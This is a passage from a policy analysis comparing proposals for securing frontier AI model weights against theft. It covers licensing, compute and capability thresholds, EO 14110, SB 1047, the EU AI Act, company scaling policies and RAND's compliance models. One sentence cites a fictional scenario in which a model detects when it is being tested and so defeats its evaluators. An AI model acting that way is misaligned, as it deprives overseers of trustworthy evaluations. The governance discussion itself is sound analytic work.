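The paper argues for licensing development because a thief can take a model before its release, so a rule that applies only from release would come too late. Developers also use new models internally and test them with paid workers before launch, which blurs the boundary between development and deployment. A development licence could require a company to have enough security to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess risks before a new training run.

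Anderljung and colleagues cited two precedents. Experimental aircraft need special certification before test flights, and the Federal Select Agent Program requires people who possess certain dangerous germs or toxins to register, follow handling rules, assess security risks and accept inspections. The Select Agent Program is the closer parallel to model weights because it regulates possession of dangerous materials, whether or not the holder uses them.

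They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules seemed inadequate. They did not want it for the AI systems of 2023. Until licensing was justified, government could develop standards and require companies to disclose information. A supervisory authority could also inspect sites, fine companies, publish the names of offenders and, in serious cases, bar them from the market.

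The paper covers weight security only briefly. It lists "state-of-the-art security measures" last among additional practices that needed further work, without defining them or specifying a class of attacker they should withstand. A licensing body would have had to find the content of its security rules elsewhere.

### Converting the compute thresholds

CNAS suggested in a footnote that a threshold of around 10^27 bit operations would capture the next generation of models. As of June 2023, a training run of that size cost about $100 million, which only a handful of developers could afford. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. The two thresholds use different units, so they can't be compared directly.

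CNAS cited *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, for its definition of operations. Export controls at the time rated a chip by multiplying its operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* calls this measure "bits x TOPS", where TOPS means trillions of operations per second. An operation on 16-bit numbers therefore counts as 16 bit operations, and one on 8-bit numbers counts as eight.

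The order's threshold was 10^26 operations, whatever their precision, while CNAS's threshold varies with precision. At 16 bits, which developers mostly used to train large models in 2023, CNAS's threshold is 10^27 ÷ 16, or 6.25 × 10^25 operations, which is lower than the order's. At 8 bits, it is 1.25 × 10^26, which is higher.

| Training run | Bit operations | Over CNAS's 10^27? | Over the order's 10^26? |
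|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25 operations, all at 16 bits | 1.28 × 10^27 | Yes | No |
| 8 × 10^25 operations, half at 16 bits and half at 8 | 9.6 × 10^26 | No | No |
| 8 × 10^25 operations, all at 8 bits | 6.4 × 10^26 | No | No |
| 1.1 × 10^26 operations, all at 8 bits | 8.8 × 10^26 | No | Yes |

A developer could escape CNAS's threshold by switching half of its arithmetic to 8 bits. This is realistic, since the Chinese company DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic for its V3 model at 8 bits in 2024. If lower precision reduces a model's ability only slightly, counting operations is the better guide to danger, because switching to 8 bits does not lower the count. CNAS offered its number only as a rough starting point and wanted government to set the thresholds with technical experts.

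CNAS's proposed data centre rule needs a time or budget limit as well as a compute threshold, because it would cover sites that could supply the threshold amount of compute within that limit. If the threshold is 6.25 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits and the limit is 90 days, the rule would cover sites with about 20,000 or more Nvidia H100 chips, assuming each chip achieves 40 per cent of its peak of about 10^15 operations per second. With a limit of 180 days, it would cover sites with about 10,000 or more. A developer might also split a training run across several smaller sites, so the rule would need to count linked sites together.

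Any fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a run of 1.25 × 10^25 operations would match what 10^26 achieves today. Anderljung and colleagues, who used 10^26 as an example, suggested that a formula could lower the threshold as new models scored better on standard tests. CNAS expected the threshold for licences to rise slowly as safeguards improved, so that it would not hold back small companies. Both adjustments are reasonable, but for weight security the case for lowering the threshold is stronger, because better safeguards in a company's own products do not restrain someone who has stolen the weights.

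### Gladstone AI's two stages

Gladstone AI wanted binding rules sooner. Its action plan for the State Department, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), was dated 26 February 2024 and followed conversations with more than 200 people that began in October 2022, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*. The plan warned that inadequate security could let an adversary steal the most advanced American models and turn them into weapons against the United States.

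In the first stage, lasting one to three years, the executive branch would impose interim safeguards on advanced AI systems and their developers, and an interagency task force would oversee them. Congress would then create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with power to write rules and grant licences. Congress would also make companies and individuals liable for harm under civil and criminal law, and define emergency powers for fast-moving incidents.

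The plan frames its limits in terms of a "breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that equals the best existing one. Its example regime aims to keep that time at 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, even under worst-case assumptions. Stealing the weights would let a rival skip the training immediately, so limits on chips and training runs can keep rivals 18 months behind only if the leading developers also keep their weights secure.

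According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report*, the full report sets out tiers of regulation beginning at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations. The report treats a leak of weights from the middle tier as irreversible and potentially a significant national security risk. A model could also enter that tier on capability, by scoring 70 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The report considers models above 10^25 operations too dangerous to develop for the time being. That top tier would have included GPT-4, which outsiders estimate took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, although the model falls below both CNAS's threshold and the executive order's.

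A commenter, evidently a co-author of the report, replied that the numbers illustrated a method and were not recommendations. The executive summary supports this, since Harris and colleagues expected regulators to set and update their own thresholds. Mowshowitz answered that people would treat the examples as proposals anyway. He supported the tiered structure but thought duties to guard weights would in practice have to start at about 10^26.

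By his account, the report also proposed making developers civilly liable if they failed in a duty of care, which included safeguarding weights. A company that a licensing agency had missed could still be held liable, but only after harm had occurred and a court had traced it to the theft of the company's weights. In a guide for Congress that June, Gladstone AI (2024) more tentatively asked legislators to "explore" licensing, liability and whistleblower protections.

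### Preparing for an emergency

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, considered weight theft as a crisis that government might have to manage. In one of their three scenarios, a foreign actor steals a powerful system's weights. They recommended that the government ensure "relevant security protections" are in place before anyone develops sufficiently capable systems, because a leak could badly weaken its ability to respond.

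Wasil and colleagues' recommendation outlines a capability threshold, but it does not define the capability or the protections, and it leaves open whether a law should require them. Their inspection proposal is more concrete. Government auditors would work inside companies whose systems matter to national security, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants, with privileged access to security-relevant information. An inspector on site might notice within days that a company had relaxed its rules on copying weights, a change that a written report could omit.

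### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 required companies developing certain powerful models, or showing an intent to develop them, to tell the federal government who owned and possessed the weights and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. These companies also had to describe how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats and share the results of capability tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

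The order defined the models it covered partly by capability, including those that could evade human control, enable powerful cyberattacks or substantially help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. Until the Commerce Department wrote detailed technical conditions, however, the order used compute as a proxy for these dangers, and the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, because smaller models of this kind might be dangerous.

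Weak security did not violate the order. Officials who received an alarming report could have warned the company or raised the matter publicly, but the reporting provision gave them no standard to enforce. The reports would still have shown officials which companies held valuable weights, and differences between the companies' answers could have helped NIST write a realistic standard.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

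### The security standard in California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have gone further by requiring good security. The legislature passed it in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and certain modified versions of them. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not removed the cost condition.

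Before training began, a developer would have needed reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorised access to the model and its misuse. These protections had to be appropriate to the model's risks, including the risk from advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and patient hacking groups that often work for states. This requirement came closer than any of the federal texts to specifying an attacker. It did not define how much protection was reasonable, so a court might have had to decide whether a company needed something like RAND's SL3 or SL4.

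Developers would also have had to write and follow a safety and security protocol, hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and report the theft or escape of weights to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model. The bill would not have created a licence or required developers to get the state's permission to start training.

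The attorney general could have sought a court order against a company that broke these rules. The main civil penalty applied only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, it was capped at 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, or $10 million for a $100 million training run. The fine alone might not have justified the expense of strong security.

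The bill covered only models that met both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, so its scope would narrow as compute became cheaper. If the price of compute halved, a run of 10^26 operations that once cost $100 million would cost $50 million, and only runs at least twice that size would still be covered. This protected smaller developers from a rule aimed at the richest companies, but equally capable models would gradually leave the bill's scope as they became cheaper to train.

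Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based only on their size and cost, and warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He thought the bill could give the public a false sense of security. His objection applies to compute thresholds in general, and the natural alternative is to judge models by what they can do.

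### When a developer learns what a model can do

Capability thresholds fit the risk better than compute thresholds, because the danger of a stolen model depends on what a thief can do with it, and training compute predicts this only roughly. A smaller model with better data or methods may have dangerous skills that a larger one lacks. Another commenter on Mowshowitz's article pointed out that compute thresholds also encourage developers to make their models more efficient to stay below the limit.

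Capability thresholds are hard to apply to models that have not yet been built. Both CNAS and Anderljung et al. said that no reliable method existed for predicting a planned model's dangerous capabilities. For the same reason, Anderljung et al. could not find a fully satisfactory legal definition of frontier AI. Some of the co-authors preferred to cover any development that pushed beyond existing models, for instance by using more compute than any model already in use.

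A security duty based on capability could take effect long after a model's weights become worth stealing. In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model for 100 days and saves copies along the way. By day 70, the saved copy already outperforms every released model. Testing begins on day 100, and on day 130 testers find that the model can help a novice make a biological weapon, which triggers the duty. If the developer then needs at least six months to introduce SL3 controls, the low end of RAND's estimate, it will not finish until about day 310. Valuable weights would have lacked those controls for about 240 days. A compute threshold would have triggered the duty before training began.

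Earlier testing would shorten the gap, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested testing models partway through training and using small-scale versions to predict what the full model would do. But CNAS warned that a thief can cheaply train a stolen model further and draw out abilities its developer never saw. Passing the developer's tests is therefore weak evidence that the weights would be harmless if stolen. In one of Wasil and colleagues' fictional scenarios, the model can detect when it is being tested, so its evaluators no longer know how far to trust their results.

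Compute and capability thresholds work best together. A compute threshold can require basic protection and early tests before training starts, and the test results can then determine how much more security the model needs. Anderljung and colleagues similarly proposed exempting models below a clear compute level and judging the rest by their risk. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted extra scrutiny for any model that met at least one of several thresholds, including one for training compute.

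### Company scaling policies

Developers had already started to combine compute and capability in their own rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined AI Safety Levels, each with tests for dangerous capabilities and matching safeguards. A model would reach the third level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to act autonomously. Anthropic would then need security strong enough that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights and states could do so only at significant expense. It promised to pause training if it could not meet the security requirements in time.

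Anthropic promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", meaning training compute adjusted for better methods, so that it wouldn't discover a dangerous ability too late. It based the level of security on the model's capabilities.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in draft in December 2023, rated models from low to critical in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats. OpenAI would test models after each doubling of effective compute. OpenAI promised to harden its security by the time a model reached the "high" level, and to start that work if it forecast that a model would get there. Forecasts can be wrong, but defences will be ready when a capability appears only if work on them starts beforehand. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, linked levels of weight security to "critical capability levels".

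These policies show that companies can define a capability threshold for security in writing. They are weaker evidence that such a threshold constrains companies, because each company chose its own threshold, ran most of the tests, judged the results and could rewrite the policy. SB 1047 would have addressed part of this problem by requiring a written protocol and an audit, but each developer would still have drafted its own protocol.

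### Authority, innovation and premature rules

Critics of the executive order questioned whether the president had the authority to require the reports. He relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence and collect information about it. Requiring reports under such a law is easier to defend than imposing a security standard or a licence. According to Mowshowitz, Gladstone's full report named the act as one of four laws that might support its interim safeguards, but acknowledged that these laws might not apply.

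An act of Congress would largely remove this doubt and be harder for the next president to cancel. It would need careful drafting, because in June 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. A regulator with only vague powers could therefore lose in court if it changed a threshold. Congress could expressly let an agency update the threshold, and could list the factors the agency must consider, such as the scale and likelihood of harm. Anderljung and colleagues suggested such a list to stop a regulator from steadily extending its own reach.

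One objection to these requirements is that they could slow innovation, since compliance takes money and time. Anderljung and colleagues worried that badly designed rules could even slow research on making AI safer. They proposed clear exemptions for small and academic developers, and subsidies for smaller companies that needed a licence. They also feared that companies would move abroad, and suggested applying the rules to any model that people in the country can use, wherever its developer trained it. A regulator can test the behaviour of such a model by examining the product, but weight security is harder to check because an inspector has to visit a site that may be in another country.

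Gladstone replied in its full report that security rules benefit American companies on the whole, because theft gives their work to foreign competitors. This is a good answer to the claim that such rules would make the United States lose its lead, but it does not help a company that loses customers at home while it overhauls its security. Mowshowitz accepted the argument for security but thought that thresholds as low as Gladstone's examples would push development overseas, mostly to friendly countries such as Britain.

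Other critics thought that rules would come too early and then be hard to change. Anderljung and colleagues shared this concern. Experts were still learning what the models could do, and a regulator without enough technical staff might defer to the companies it was supposed to supervise. Mowshowitz thought the government's poor regulatory record was the best argument against acting at all, and criticised Gladstone for not answering it. He still favoured action, partly because a catastrophe might leave no chance to correct the mistake of waiting.

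That reply is stronger for weights than for most AI rules, because legislators can repeal a bad security rule but nobody can undo a theft. Basic security, such as RAND's SL1 and SL2, is also better understood than tests for dangerous capabilities, so requiring it before a large training run would carry little risk of writing the wrong methods into law. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) includes security measures among the duties a law could impose on frontier developers. It favours starting with broad principles under close supervision and adding specific rules as knowledge improves.

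### Thresholds in current law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's order, and the outside estimate puts GPT-4 above the EU's. A company can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities. Developers of models in this category must meet a loosely worded standard, an adequate level of cybersecurity.

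An EU code of practice gives developers a way to show compliance. Its drafters assumed that only about five to 15 companies would be covered, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. According to the site's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they continue to develop or deploy it. A compute threshold brings a company under the rules, and assessments of risk and capability determine what it must do next.

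Governor Newsom signed a later California bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including compute used for later fine-tuning, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. A developer can be penalised for failing to follow its own framework, but the law sets no minimum level of security.

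## How the proposals divided duties between government and developers

Everyone who wrote about weight theft in 2023–2024 wanted frontier developers to improve their security, but they proposed very different roles for government. The table compares six proposals. "Inferred" marks an answer that a proposal implies but does not state. CSET's row comes from its 2025 blog post.

| Proposal | Who sets the security goal | Who supplies threat knowledge | Who pays | Who checks | What follows from failure |
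|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | The company, choosing among RAND's levels | Hired experts and published guidance, with national security agencies mainly at SL5 | The company (inferred) | The company and outside testers | Outside the report's scope |
| Fist and colleagues of CNAS, 2023 | A new regulator, using standards shaped by technical experts | Not stated for theft | Developers and data centres (inferred) | Internal auditors, outside evaluators and the regulator | Loss of a licence or contract (inferred), possibly liability |
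| Institute for Progress, 2024 | Government, for sites in special compute zones | US intelligence agencies, working with companies | Companies for security (inferred), with government sharing power costs | Government (inferred) | Loss of the zone's benefits (inferred) |
| CSET, 2025 | The company, guided by best practices that CAISI helps to develop | Agencies and companies, in both directions | Government for research, companies for the rest (inferred) | The public, outside researchers and whistleblowers | Public exposure (inferred), penalty not stated |
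| Gladstone AI, 2024 | The executive branch, then a new regulator | Government (inferred) | Developers (inferred) | An interagency task force, then the regulator | Loss of a licence (inferred), civil and criminal liability |
| Anthropic, 2023 | NIST for model development, labs for the rest | Labs and agencies, through a sub-sector of IT | Labs (inferred) | Contracting agencies (inferred) | Loss of contracts (inferred), perhaps regulation later |

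The proposals were vaguest about money. None would have had the government pay directly for a lab's guards, locks or security staff. The loans, tax credits and faster environmental reviews that Arnab Datta of the Institute for Progress later described would make electricity cheaper or quicker to get, but would not reduce the cost of security. CSET came closest to reducing that cost by proposing that DARPA and its intelligence counterpart, IARPA, fund work on secure interfaces for models, which could produce open-source tools for any developer.

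CSET also proposed an unusual check on developers, a secure line on which employees could tell a government body that their company was breaking its stated commitments or otherwise threatening national security. Employees may know how many colleagues can copy the weights long before an auditor arrives. CSET wanted legal protection for employees who used the line and suggested that payments might be appropriate, because reporting an employer can damage a career.

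### A dangerous test result and a foreign intelligence service

In a hypothetical case, a lab is halfway through training a model when early tests suggest that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. At that point, 60 researchers can copy the weights. Meanwhile, a US agency learns that a foreign intelligence service is approaching the lab's engineers. Neither the lab nor the agency knows what the other has learned.

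The lab should act first, cutting the number of people who can copy the weights that same day. It doesn't need anyone's permission, and it can restore access if the test result proves wrong. The lab and the agency should then share what they know. Government scientists can check the biological result while investigators look into the approaches. Someone then has to decide whether training may continue behind the existing defences, and outside testers have to check any new ones.

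Under RAND's 2024 report, a lab would do nearly all the work of securing its model weights itself. It would decide which security level the model needed and hire people with experience of state attackers. It might ask national security agencies for help if it aimed for SL5, the highest level. But no agency would have a duty to warn the lab about threats, and nobody could stop it from training the model if it settled for SL2.

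Under CNAS's proposals, government would have acted months earlier, because the lab would ideally have needed a licence before training began. Outside evaluators would then help examine the dangerous result. Fist and colleagues generally preferred evaluators and regulators to visit a secure site rather than receive a model over the internet, which would help here because each extra copy gives the foreign service another target. They also wanted intelligence agencies to assess whether publishing a model would help rivals, but they proposed no way of warning a lab that spies were after it. The basic standards they named would not guarantee that the lab could keep those spies out.

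The Institute for Progress also proposed that government act early, by setting security requirements for data centres in special compute zones. These requirements would depend on the site, so an alarming test result would not automatically tighten them, and a lab that trained elsewhere would not have to meet them.

CSET's approach best combines the two pieces of information. Agencies would share what they knew about the threat, and CAISI and the national laboratories would use classified data to assess the biological risk. The Department of Homeland Security would lead emergency preparations. If managers hid the result, an employee could report them, but no official could order the lab to restrict access or pause training.

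Gladstone AI proposed a regulator that could withhold a licence, and emergency powers for the government. Until Congress acted, officials would depend on existing laws that might not apply. They would also have to learn of the test result in time to act.

Under Anthropic's 2023 recommendations, a bribed engineer would need a colleague's approval to access the weights. Labs and agencies could share news of bribery attempts through a proposed sub-sector of IT. Anthropic expected to strengthen security as models improved, but its post did not tie any measure to a particular test result, so no test result would oblige a lab to do more.

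Anthropic later faced part of this situation. In May 2025, according to Mitch and colleagues, it said it could not rule out that its latest Claude model could aid the development of biological weapons. It introduced stricter safeguards, including two-party authorisation and limits on outgoing data. Under its own policy, Anthropic designed these measures to stop non-state attackers, which would be weaker opponents than the foreign intelligence service in the example.

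### Knowledge, incentives and authority

The proposals differ largely because they address different problems. Suppose a lab's managers let all 60 researchers keep their access to the model weights. If the managers don't know that spies are approaching the staff, a warning is enough. If they know but fear that tighter controls will put them two months behind a rival, they need a reward or a rule that binds the rival too. If they think the danger is exaggerated and refuse to act, only someone with legal authority can make them.

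CSET's proposals mainly addressed gaps in knowledge. CSET described them as relatively light-touch and low-cost, and thought government could carry out many of them under existing law. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. This, too, concerns knowledge and skills that companies lack.

The Institute for Progress put more weight on incentives. It produced *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* (2025) with the Foundation for American Innovation, American Compass and the New American Industrial Alliance Foundation. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, on the playbook's website, calls the lack of investment in security a "clear market failure". Building in a few chosen regions would also mean fewer parties have to coordinate.

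Gladstone AI focused mainly on government authority, while CNAS combined authority with incentives. Besides proposing licences and contract conditions, Fist and colleagues asked Congress to consider whether liability law was adequate for frontier AI, partly because people who cause harm with a widely available model may be unable to compensate the victims. Victims would have even more difficulty suing a foreign intelligence service. Their options included strict liability, under which victims need not prove that the developer was careless, and an industry-financed compensation fund. Strict liability would give developers a reason to prevent theft, but a shared fund would do so only if companies with weak security paid more into it.

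Anthropic's post addresses the knowledge problem with information sharing, the incentive problem with purchasing rules and the authority problem with possible regulation. It gives little detail on any of the three.

Government may also lack the authority to help. Mitch and colleagues considered having the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) check lab staff for ties to foreign intelligence services without granting them clearances. The checks could include foreign nationals, but DCSA would first need new legal authority and procedures.

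### Where the proposals combine and where they conflict

Because the proposals address different problems, government could adopt several at once. RAND's security levels could serve as targets, and an agency's warnings about threats could help a lab decide which level it needed. Faster permits could make the expense of reaching that level worthwhile, and a regulator could step in if the lab still refused to meet it.

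CSET's approach depends on companies telling officials about dangerous capabilities, but a lab may keep quiet if the same officials can stop its training run. A law could weaken that incentive by penalising concealment much more heavily than discovery. Reporting a dangerous capability would still delay the lab, so it would have some reason not to test for one.

If the law already requires every developer to reach SL3, government has little reason to reward them with faster permits for doing so. It could instead reserve faster permits for companies that reach SL4.

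CNAS and CSET partly disagreed about how much to disclose publicly about what models can do. Fist and colleagues warned that full openness might draw attention to dangerous capabilities and help malicious users develop them. They thought the public should sometimes receive only a summary. CSET accepted that government might want to keep such capabilities secret for a time, but saw strong reasons for eventually making even sensitive information public. In the example, the foreign service would learn from immediate publication exactly why the model was worth stealing, so the lab should secure the weights first.

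The proposals conflict most sharply over growth in AI computing power. If a government adopted Gladstone AI's illustrative limit on training runs, it would have little use for the five-gigawatt clusters that the Institute for Progress wanted, except to run existing models.

### RAND's four compliance models

RAND returned to government's role in 2025, when Mitch and colleagues outlined four approaches to improving security at AI labs. They drew on security rules in other American industries and on 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Few interviewees worked at AI labs at the time, and some federal officials were reluctant to take part during the change of administration. Public data on the regulated companies' security was also too limited to show which system worked best. The study's ratings of the four approaches are therefore informed judgements.

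Under the proposal for government-enforced standards, Congress would turn CAISI into a regulator within the Commerce Department. Developers would fall into three tiers by training compute. Those above 10^26 operations would need plans to defend against attacks by states, and those between 10^23 and 10^26 would have to meet a basic list of controls. Top-tier developers would undergo regular audits and government break-in tests, and every covered lab would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

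Mitch and colleagues rated this approach highest for both security and likely compliance, but thought it would burden companies most. It still might not protect the lab in the example. If the lab's model was trained using 5 × 10^25 operations, it would be in the middle tier regardless of how much it could help with biological weapons. Even the top tier's goals would correspond roughly to SL3 and SL4, which would not reliably stop a top-priority operation by a leading state.

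The study's suggested cap on fines would also weaken its sample penalties. A critical failure would bring a fine of at least $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million a day until the lab fixed it, but total fines could not exceed, for example, 2 per cent of annual revenue. A lab with $1 billion in annual revenue would reach its $20 million limit after two days, and further delay would bring no more fines. The regulator's strongest power would be to halt training, which the study reserves for repeated or severe violations. In less extreme cases, the lab might have 30 days to repair a critical weakness, which could be long enough for a spy to exploit it.

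Under one proposal, the White House budget office would extend FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for federal use, to AI developers whose models federal agencies use. A developer would choose an accredited assessor, and approval might last two years. If the developer failed to fix a serious problem, officials could suspend or withdraw approval.

Under this approach, the required security depends on the government's data and how agencies use the AI. A model that handled personnel records might need only SL1 to SL3 even if it could help build a biological weapon, because the agency would not be using that ability. A model that analysed Secret or Top Secret material would need the equivalent of SL5, which RAND said in 2024 was not yet achievable.

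In an **industry consortium**, AI developers and security experts would write shared standards, with government officials attending but not voting. Independent auditors would inspect the members. The consortium would publish a list of certified models and could suspend a member's certificate or publicise its failures. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to follow the rules.

NERC, an electricity industry body, ran voluntary reliability standards for years, but some companies did not fully follow them. NERC asked for legal backing, and in 2005 Congress gave it power to penalise offenders. An AI consortium without similar power could tell a lab to restrict access, but the lab could leave the consortium instead of complying.

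**Self-regulation with closer cooperation.** Companies would choose their own security measures, and government would help with standards, intelligence, penetration testing and staff vetting. Mitch and colleagues suggested that labs deal with a single lead agency, because interviewees complained of having too many government contacts. One person from industry said government shared too much technical data that companies could get elsewhere and too little information that could guide executives' decisions.

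Government testers could offer more than most private firms. CISA once spent about eight months imitating a state attack on a federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. For labs wary of letting officials into their networks, the study suggests starting with "purple teaming", in which the lab's defenders watch and respond as the testers attack. But CISA lost some of its testers in early 2025, and military test teams already had trouble finding and keeping staff.

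The strongest lesson from the other industries is that an independent party must check compliance. The US health department once relied mainly on health care organisations' own assessments under the privacy law HIPAA. After it stopped doing so, its audits found widespread failures. Official oversight can also be understaffed. Between 2010 and 2023, the department's investigative staff shrank by 30 per cent while complaints and incidents rose. AI regulators would have an advantage, because a small team can monitor a handful of frontier developers much more closely than a million health care organisations.

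### How the earlier proposals fit the four models

The regulator proposed by CNAS and the agency proposed by Gladstone AI are closest to government-enforced standards. The contract conditions that CNAS and Anthropic wanted resemble authorisation for federal use, although both organisations also wanted to cover cloud providers. CSET's proposals mostly fit self-regulation with closer cooperation, as does Anthropic's request for information sharing. Mitch and colleagues used RAND's security levels, which are not themselves a compliance model, to describe the protection that several of the compliance models would require.

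None of the six earlier proposals included an equivalent of the industry consortium. CSET wanted the Frontier Model Forum to pass information between companies and agencies, but did not ask it to certify its members or expel those with weak security.

The bargain the Institute for Progress proposed also fits none of the four. Like federal authorisation, it offers companies a benefit for accepting security rules, but the benefit is power and permits, which could attract a developer that never sells to government. Liability does not fit either, because victims would enforce it through the courts after the harm. Nor do the emergency powers Gladstone AI proposed, which would let officials act in a crisis without waiting for a lab to miss a repair deadline.
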